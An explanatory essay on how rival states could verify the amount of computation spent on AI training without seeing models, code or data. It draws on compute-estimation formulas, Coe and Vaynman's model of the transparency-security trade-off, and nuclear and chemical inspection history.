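# Verifying How Much AI Computation a State Runs Without Seeing What It Computes

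## What the regime would disclose and what it would hide

Confidential verification of AI computation means proving how much computing a state spends on artificial intelligence while keeping its models, code and data secret. It is still mostly a proposal. Two rival governments might both prefer that neither secretly train an extremely powerful AI system. They would need this kind of verification for an agreement because neither would hold back on the other's word alone or show the other its models.

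The reference case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set quantity of computation, and to prohibit any run of that size that is not declared and monitored. To check compliance, a monitor might want chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips were used, network traffic and details of the training itself. These could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, which facilities support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. The transparency-security trade-off is that information that proves compliance can also help a rival in a later conflict. Engineers have responded with designs meant to disclose only a quantity, or one fact, and keep everything else inside the building.

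### Chips, models and training runs

A state would most want to hide the weights of its AI models, the billions of numbers that make up most of a model and determine its output for a given input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. In training, a program runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of words or fragments of words. In inference, the later use of the model, the weights stay fixed and users enter prompts. The state would also want to hide the code, the data, the prompts and outputs, and the purpose of the work.

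Training and inference run on much the same hardware. Both use AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that do many simple calculations in parallel, and data centres supply thousands of these chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. If a government says it uses its chips only for inference, somebody therefore has to check that claim.

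Engineers measure both kinds of work as compute. They count the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Large training runs need many chips because they take so many operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, a single chip would need about 3,200 years to do the work, so Meta used 16,384 of them.

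Developers also need time and power. Training a leading model typically takes two to four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at the largest site, in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

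These physical demands are why verification proposals concentrate on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. TSMC alone makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

### Estimating a run from four numbers

Erben and colleagues give a formula for the size of a training run that uses only facts about hardware:

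total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% during language model training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier steps to finish.

Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

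10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This cluster would cross that threshold on its 29th day. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need around 145,000 such chips to finish in the same 100 days.

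The four inputs include no weights, code or data, so a verifying state could know all of them without knowing how the model works or what it is for. The other common method of estimation multiplies the number of active weights by the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words in the data) and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. But it requires knowing the size of the model and of its dataset, which developers often treat as proprietary. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators partly for this reason.

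The hardware method can still disclose the chips' utilisation rate, which may be confidential, though it is usually less sensitive than a model's design. It can also disclose the number format that the developer chose, because peak speed depends on it. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An inspected state could withhold either detail, but the estimate would then be less precise. If the verifying state knows only that utilisation lies between 20% and 60%, its estimate for the 10,000-chip cluster runs from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could conclude that the inspected state had breached a limit of 10²⁵, but it couldn't tell whether the state had breached a limit of 3 × 10²⁵.

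### Four degrees of access

How much a state must disclose depends on which rule the other side wants to check. Verification proposals cover four levels of access.

| Degree of access | What the verifying state learns | A rule it could check |
|---|---|---|
| The total only | How many FLOP or chip-hours a site used | A ceiling on all computation at the site |
| The broad kind of work | How that total divides between training, inference and non-AI work | A ceiling on training |
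| One proven fact | The answer to one agreed question about the contents | A requirement that a model pass a safety test before release |
| Full sight of the contents | The weights, code, data, prompts or outputs themselves | Almost any rule about models |

A site's total computation can show that a small site did not carry out a large training run on its own. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of 16-bit arithmetic even at full utilisation, although it could contribute to a run spread over several sites. For the largest operators, a total reveals very little about how the computing power was used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the rates of the worked example, a fleet that size performs about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough for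 twelve training runs the size of Grok 4's. A company that trained nothing and only answered its customers' queries could report the same total.

This is a reason to disclose the broad kind of work as well. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, so knowing the split would halve the uncertainty in a case like this one. Some uncertainty would remain because laboratories use much of their research compute for experiments rather than for the final training run of a new model.

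Measuring the electricity supplied to a chip can reveal what kind of work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a classifier that takes five-second stretches of this measurement from a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, and reduces each to 25 numerical features. It first separates AI from non-AI work and then training from inference. A stretch counts as training if it contains at least one complete update of the weights. Power meters and bandwidth monitors of this sort appeal to an inspected state because, as the UN board notes, they cannot verify what goes on inside the computation.

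Proving one fact about the contents requires different technology. As Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. In an August 2026 pilot of this approach, Google DeepMind (2026) let outside evaluators, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, put confidential test questions to a commercial Gemini Flash-Lite model. The tests ran inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of the chips, so the evaluators did not see the model's weights and Google did not see the questions. However, the parties cooperated willingly, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Hostile governments would not accept either condition. Harack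 doubts that current versions of the technology would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

Inspectors who are allowed to see the contents of a computation can have different degrees of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which evaluators send queries and read the outputs, from grey-box access to some of a model's internal states and white-box access to all of them. Even black-box access to a secret military model would reveal something its owner wanted to hide, because outputs are part of the contents.

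Scale-only disclosure reveals only the total amount of computation and the broad kind of work. Inspection is intrusive when the other side's inspectors can see the contents of the computation or move through the facilities that hold them. A proof of one fact about a model falls between the two, because it reveals more than scale without letting inspectors see the model.

How the figure is collected matters as much as the figure itself. MIRI's list of methods includes sending inspectors into data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Even if such a visit produced only a number, the inspectors would also have seen the cabling, the cooling plant and the staff. As Harack notes, the parties can check every byte of a program to confirm that it transmits only the agreed result, but they have no such check on what a person remembers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in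 *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore sort ten methods by the access they require, starting with those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state.

Some researchers think that disclosing only the scale of computation is not enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects totals and training-to-inference ratios to be insufficient against covert AI work, because they reveal little about whether a state is following rules such as a ban on deploying unapproved models. Cankaya would have monitors capture evidence of every piece of work. The verifying state would receive only cryptographic fingerprints of that evidence, and would later request that random samples be processed in a sealed environment that releases an answer in an agreed format.

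The objection is right about rules on which models a state may deploy. It is weaker against a plain limit on the size of training runs, because such a limit concerns only the total amount of computation and the kind of work. Even then, the verifying state has to know that the reported total is true, which may require detailed records that the inspected state keeps and never hands over.

### What the verifying state has to establish

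A declared total may be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task of checking such declarations into parts, three of which apply to any limit on compute.

- **Declared uses are truly described.** A state that reports 100 days of inference on 10,000 chips did not spend those days training.
- **Declared chips do nothing undeclared.** A state that reports a 50-day run did not start another on the 51st day and leave it out.
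- **No large stock of chips is hidden.** The state has no other data centre, and no scattered collection of chips, big enough for a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues add the task of checking that honestly declared work obeys the rules. Under a limit on scale, this only requires comparing a number with a threshold, but a rule about dangerous capabilities requires testing the model. They built their framework to cover such rules, and it has states declare weights, data and code through technology that keeps them confidential. A regime that limits only scale could work with far less disclosure. Declarations of who owns which chips are also less sensitive than declarations of what the chips did, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

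A verifying state can search for undeclared work on known chips through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets the verifying state confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The 10,000-chip cluster has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the verifying state can confirm 90% of them, the rest amount to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. The same evidence can help show that declared uses are described accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting and timestamping all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the inspected state can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

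Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps on the data passing between them, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed each layer to cover the whole task by itself, but they expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers substantially improve them.

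A state that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the regime's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. A state could also combine several violations, each too small to notice. The weakest part may well be the detection of hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can find most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100s, but cannot rule out deliberately concealed ones of between 10,000 and 100,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the size used in the worked example, passes the EU's threshold within a month. At the same speed and utilisation, 100,000 concealed chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 70% of what Grok 4 required.

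## Why states refuse intrusive inspection

Inspectors who could enter any building at short notice could look for concealed chips directly, but rival states have seldom given each other that right. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state that obeys the rules can have good reason to refuse, because inspectors who confirm that it has not armed may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

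Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their arms, when limits that preserved the balance of power could save both sides money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can remove that fear by giving the other side enough access. Coe and Vaynman therefore built a model in which giving access can itself harm a state.

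### How the model works

State B might arm, and state A wants to prevent it. In each round, they bargain over issues worth 1. Both discount the future by a factor δ below 1, so all the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ). Each round has four steps.

1. A either offers a division of the issues or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
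2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone learns at once that B is newly armed.
4. If it fails, A may still receive a signal that B tried.

When B is closed, A has only its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites, and detects an investment with probability τc. When B is open, B also admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports information, which raises the probability to τo. The basic model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because A might punish B even when B had complied.

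The two states' prospects in a conflict depend on what has happened before it. Wc(A) and Wc(B) are the values of a conflict to each state if B is unarmed and closed, Wo(A) and Wo(B) if B is unarmed and open, and Wn(A) and Wn(B) if B is newly armed. Coe and Vaynman assume that:

Wn(B) > Wc(B) ≥ Wo(B)

Wo(A) ≥ Wc(A) > Wn(A)

State B does best in a conflict if it has armed, but it may do worse if state A's inspectors have been inside its bases. The transparency-security trade-off is the difference between how well B would do in a conflict with and without those inspections. If there were no difference, B could admit inspectors at no risk.

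In Coe and Vaynman's first proposition, if there is no deal, B stays closed and invests whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or responds with an arms race or war. B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would then offer it less. The online appendix to their *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* points out that B is not trying to hide its arming, since both states know that B is investing.

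### Deals that need no inspectors

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. Their second proposition says that a deal with B closed is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wn(B) − Vp(B)]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat for one round. If the investment works, B gains the difference between its value as a newly armed state, Wn(B), and what it would get if the deal collapsed, Vp(B). The temptation equals this gain, discounted and multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of investing.

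S, on the left, is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value of the issues minus what both states would get if the deal collapsed. It is the most that A can offer B as a reward. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds, because everyone then sees that it has armed, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The expression in brackets is the probability that B loses the reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, so the issues are worth 10 in total. An investment costs B 0.3 and has a 10% chance of success. An arms race would leave A with 6.7 and B with 3, destroying 0.3, while a newly armed B could expect 8. B's temptation is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3), or 0.15. The surplus is just 0.3, so the inequality holds only if A would detect an investment at least 51% of the time. If A's intelligence services would detect it 30% of the time, the two states cannot make a closed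 deal.

The required probability of detection rises if state B can arm quickly or if its arming would greatly change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, which needs less monitoring than a complete ban because one hidden weapon matters less. Detection would need to be very reliable if a secret training run could give a state a decisive lead.

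### Deals that need inspectors

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can open up. Their third proposition sets two conditions for an open deal. The first is the same inequality with τo in place of τc, and with collapse values that allow for A attacking or racing while B is still exposed. The second is:

1 + δWo(A) − k + δ[λWn(B) + (1 − λ)Vc(B)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Vc(B) is B's value when there is no deal. The condition concerns how each state could openly abandon the agreement. A could exploit what its inspectors had learned, which is worth Wo(A). B could shut out the inspectors and start arming. An offer can keep both states in the deal only if these two alternatives together are worth no more than the issues themselves.

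If openness has no effect on a conflict, a deal is always possible and detection never has to be perfect, however strongly B is tempted to cheat. Suppose B could arm very fast and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of the cheating at once and respond at the same speed as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing.

The result changes when inspections give the inspecting state useful secrets. Coe and Vaynman define a minimum level of detection, below which the inspected state would cheat, and a maximum level of openness, above which the inspecting state would abandon the deal to exploit what it had learned. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

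In the invented example, suppose that each ten percentage points of detection probability above the original 30% shifts 0.02 of conflict value from B to A. Any detection probability between about 53% and 96% would then support a deal. If each ten points shifts 0.1 instead, B would cheat unless detection reached 63%, but above 43% no offer could both stop A from exploiting its knowledge and stop B from shutting out inspectors. The trade-off is severe in the sense that no level of access produces an agreement, and the two states race although both would be better off if they could commit not to.

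The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, as the United States and China would under an AI agreement. The surplus must then be large enough to reward both for restraint. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no mutual deal, even if the other is willing to admit inspectors.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Iraq suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence could not have verified Iraq's disarmament from outside. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned of other hidden work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

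The sites that mattered most for verification were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was covertly supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

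This evidence, which Coe and Vaynman take largely from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, is strong because it records what Iraqi officials told each other in private. Koblentz found no support for the better-known explanation, that Iraq wanted Iran to believe it still had the weapons. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance with the Washington and London naval treaties. Limits on aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making commercial planes could soon switch to bombers. France wanted inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called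 the "bareness of the cupboard", and it relied on other countries not knowing this. If France had seen the shortage, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The powers could have avoided the problem by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, because nobody would then have needed to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. Coe and Vaynman mention this option but note that the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high.

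Both superpowers recognised the trade-off between inspection and secrecy early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. When the two sides discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers in 1964, American officials decided that they could not verify it without inspecting Soviet production facilities, and that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors because satellites had improved. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, whereas the freeze would have limited the missiles themselves.

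The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one production site on each side, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Some violations would still have been possible, but detection was good enough.

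The INF case also shows that the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion. Soviet military leaders thought inspections were dangerous, and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. In August 1986 the political members of the Politburo outvoted him, having concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment. Vaynman (2026) gives domestic change a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement*. She argues that new leaders or social unrest make rivals uncertain about each other, and that states which had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

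A severe trade-off is also hard to distinguish from a convenient excuse. The appendix reports that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure is little evidence of how much of the races the trade-off caused.

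### Three inspections or seven

During the 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban, seismic instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted the right to send teams to some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet Union objected. According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, it had withdrawn an earlier offer of inspections in November 1961, saying that the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies".

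In a letter that the State Department transmitted in February 1963, Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained how the West had calculated the number of inspections to request (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). The Americans had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American estimates could justify up to 20. Better instruments had since allowed Dean to suggest eight to ten, but Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, would accept only two or three. Dean replied that three inspections would amount to one in practice, because the inspectors would never want to use up their last.

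The Soviets believed Dean had agreed to three inspections. Dean denied this, and Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev of "an honest misunderstanding" in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. By April 1963 the gap had narrowed to three inspections against seven. In a joint letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve". They raised the idea of a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly.

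If there were 60 doubtful events in a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give a 5% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven visits about 12%. If five of the 60 were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 23% with three visits and 47% with seven. Inspectors would have used seismic evidence to choose better than at random, but the difference between three and seven visits was large enough to matter to a verifying state worried about a series of tests.

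Khrushchev's reasons had more to do with security than with statistics. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, spent five hours with him in July 1962. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversations, Thompson thought Khrushchev suspected the Americans of looking for his missile sites, but probably cared more about hiding how weak the Soviet Union was by comparison. Khrushchev also objected to an American plan to cut weapons by 30% with inspectors visiting only 30% of the country. He told Thompson that the Americans would have to know his total strength before they could know what a 30% reduction was.

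On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, as the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records. In the model, such an assurance is not credible because A cannot commit to ignoring what its inspectors learn. The three governments settled for a treaty that needed no inspectors. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

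The outcome fits the model well. The dispute over the number of inspections fits it less well, since four extra visits a year would have added little to the danger Khrushchev had already accepted by offering three. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, and a treaty without inspections would serve that purpose just as well.

### Where AI data centres fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Political scientists describe dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a limit on the technology requires. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors are likely to see beyond what they came to check.

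| Technology | Can outsiders distinguish military use? | Is it widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | SALT I, monitored by satellite |
| Warships between the wars | Yes | Yes | Naval treaties without inspectors |
| Production of nuclear fuel | No | No | International inspections of civilian plants |
| Anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s | No | Yes | Three failed rounds of talks |
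| AI data centres | No | Yes | No agreement yet |

Verification had become easier by the time of SALT I partly because Soviet missiles had changed, and not only because reconnaissance satellites had improved. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre.

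States will accept intrusive inspection of a technology that is separate from the rest of their armed forces, as they have with nuclear plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about the army or air force. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to separate from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to tell the difference would pose an unacceptable risk of revealing other secrets.

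AI data centres are also difficult to inspect. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a military one with only a change of software and data. A large cloud data centre serves many customers, so an inspector looking for one forbidden run might see a bank's records, a competitor's research or a defence ministry's work. Some political scientists conclude from this that limits on military AI will fail and that governments should regulate behaviour instead.

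That conclusion is sound for a rule against military uses of AI, since checking compliance would mean looking inside the software. A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of the problem. It applies to civilian and military runs alike, so the verifying state does not have to know what a model is for, though it must still distinguish training from inference. Like the ban on all mechanised vehicles, such a limit sacrifices civilian value. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is a pure cost, but a large training run can also earn money, so a state would give up more by complying than their model accounts for.

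### When better monitoring means better spying

Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better instruments would not necessarily solve the remaining problem, because an instrument that detects violations more reliably may also collect more secrets. She examines how a technology affects monitoring from outside, concealment, and what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what an instrument collects and to prove that limit to the other side.

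Small commercial satellites make agreements more likely because they photograph a state's territory whether or not it has signed anything, so an agreement adds no new exposure. Vaynman is more doubtful about drones that fly over a state's territory with its permission, since they can change course easily and the inspected state would struggle to confirm what they had recorded. To prove that its drones were harmless, the verifying state might have to reveal how they worked, which could itself be secret.

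When a state can hide violations more easily, a deal needs more monitoring, but inspection is safer for the state if it can hide secrets unrelated to the deal. Vaynman expects most innovations to help with both kinds of concealment.

She is most pessimistic about using AI as a monitoring tool. AI can search satellite images and sensor data far faster than human analysts, but governments keep their systems secret, and even the developers cannot fully explain the results. AI also makes small disclosures more dangerous. A state once had a fair idea of which facts it needed to hide, but if its rival can combine thousands of scraps of data, the state can no longer be sure that a harmless-looking figure is harmless. For a compute agreement, these problems favour simple, well-understood instruments over the most powerful ones. Weapons inspectors had already reached the same conclusion when they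 built information barriers, which measure a secret object and display only an agreed result.

### What scale-only disclosure has to achieve

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, scale-only disclosure is meant to raise τo above the minimum that a deal requires while keeping Wo(A) close to Wc(A) and the inspected state's disclosure loss, Wc(B) − Wo(B), close to zero. The verifying state would become much more likely to detect a forbidden training run but hardly better placed to win a war or an AI race. If engineers could achieve this, the two states would be near the case in which a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

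Verifying the amount of computation without seeing its content works only if the disclosed figures, combined with everything the rival already knows, add almost nothing to the rival's prospects in a conflict. Hiding the models, code and data does not guarantee this, because the quantity can itself be the secret. Britain in the 1930s wanted to hide how little war material it had, and Khrushchev wanted to hide how few missiles he had. Similarly, an honest total would expose a government that had far less compute than its rivals believed. The condition is more likely to hold where outsiders can already estimate fairly well how many chips a country has, because they would learn little from the official figure.

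## How weapons inspectors confirmed facts without seeing designs

For decades, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have confirmed facts about things whose designs they could not see. The methods used under treaties were mostly forms of counting. Scientists have also built devices that can test whether a warhead is real without showing what is inside it, but no treaty has used them.

### Counting missiles and warheads

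The INF Treaty had the simplest counting rule because it allowed no land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Any banned missile found later would have been a violation, so neither state had to reveal how many other missiles it owned.

The Soviet Union could still make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20 inside its launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed a detector in the late 1980s to measure the difference, according to Sandia Lab News. Inspectors later used such detectors under the START and New START treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.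 An honest state revealed no warhead design in these tests, because the objects contained no warheads.

Both sides had to trust the detector. The inspected state needed to know that it recorded nothing beyond the agreed measurement, and the inspectors needed to know that nobody had tampered with it. Negotiators therefore agreed on the equipment in advance. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists what each team could bring, including spare batteries, and requires the inspected state to supply the satellite receivers.

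Under START, signed in 1991, each missile counted as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type. Inspectors checked only that it carried no more than that number. The rule kept each missile's actual warhead count secret but inflated the totals. In July 2009 the treaty's count for the United States was over 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

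New START, which entered into force in 2011, counted the warheads actually on the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists each side's limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases.

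1. The inspected state declared the total number of warheads on the missiles at the base.
2. When the inspectors arrived, it told them how many were on each missile.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The inspected state covered the warheads to hide their details, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers.

The inspected state could not know which missile the inspectors would choose. If it had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would have been only about 10%, but the violation would have mattered much less.

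A cover that hides a warhead's design might also hide an extra warhead. Under the first START treaty, Russia agreed to additional measurements, visual checks and seals for the covers on its SS-25s, according to a text published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Inspectors could then confirm that each cover sat exactly as it had in an earlier demonstration.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START or New START. But these systems worked only while governments were willing to admit inspectors. Russia blocked New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China has less reason to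 accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In November 2026 the three presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

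### Managed access to chemical plants

Counting is of little use in a chemical plant, where the same equipment can make pesticides or nerve agents and trade secrets may be anywhere in the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site on another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse outright, but it can limit what the inspectors see. It may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a random share of the buildings to inspect. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it keeps from them is not being used to violate the treaty.

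The inspected state may also restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances on the convention's lists. Inspectors bring their own analyser, which the state can examine. The analyser's software has a "blinded" mode that displays only matches with a library of relevant chemicals and hides all other results. Inspectors have analysed samples on site during routine inspections of civilian plants since 2006.

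Managed access is less proven at sites that a state badly wants to protect. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access also depends a good deal on judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a machine was shrouded to protect a trade secret or to hide a violation.

### Information barriers

New START's inspectors didn't have to prove that the objects under the covers were real warheads, because a state had no reason to fit dummies that would count against its own limit. But if a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a state could cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. Inspectors would then need to authenticate each warhead, and the measurements that prove a warhead is genuine also reveal its design.

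An information barrier takes these measurements inside a sealed box and shows only a "yes" or "no", for example with a green or red light. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser divide the tests into two types. An attribute test checks whether the object has properties that any warhead should have. A template test checks whether it matches another object that both sides accept as genuine.

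Russian scientists built an attribute system, with American support, under a 1996–2002 initiative between the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It asked three questions:

- Is plutonium present?
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material?

The thresholds reveal little about any particular warhead, but a cheat can use them to work out exactly what will pass. A plain 2.1-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would satisfy all three. The designers of the inspection can add tests, such as one for symmetry, but a longer list describes a warhead more closely and may itself become sensitive.

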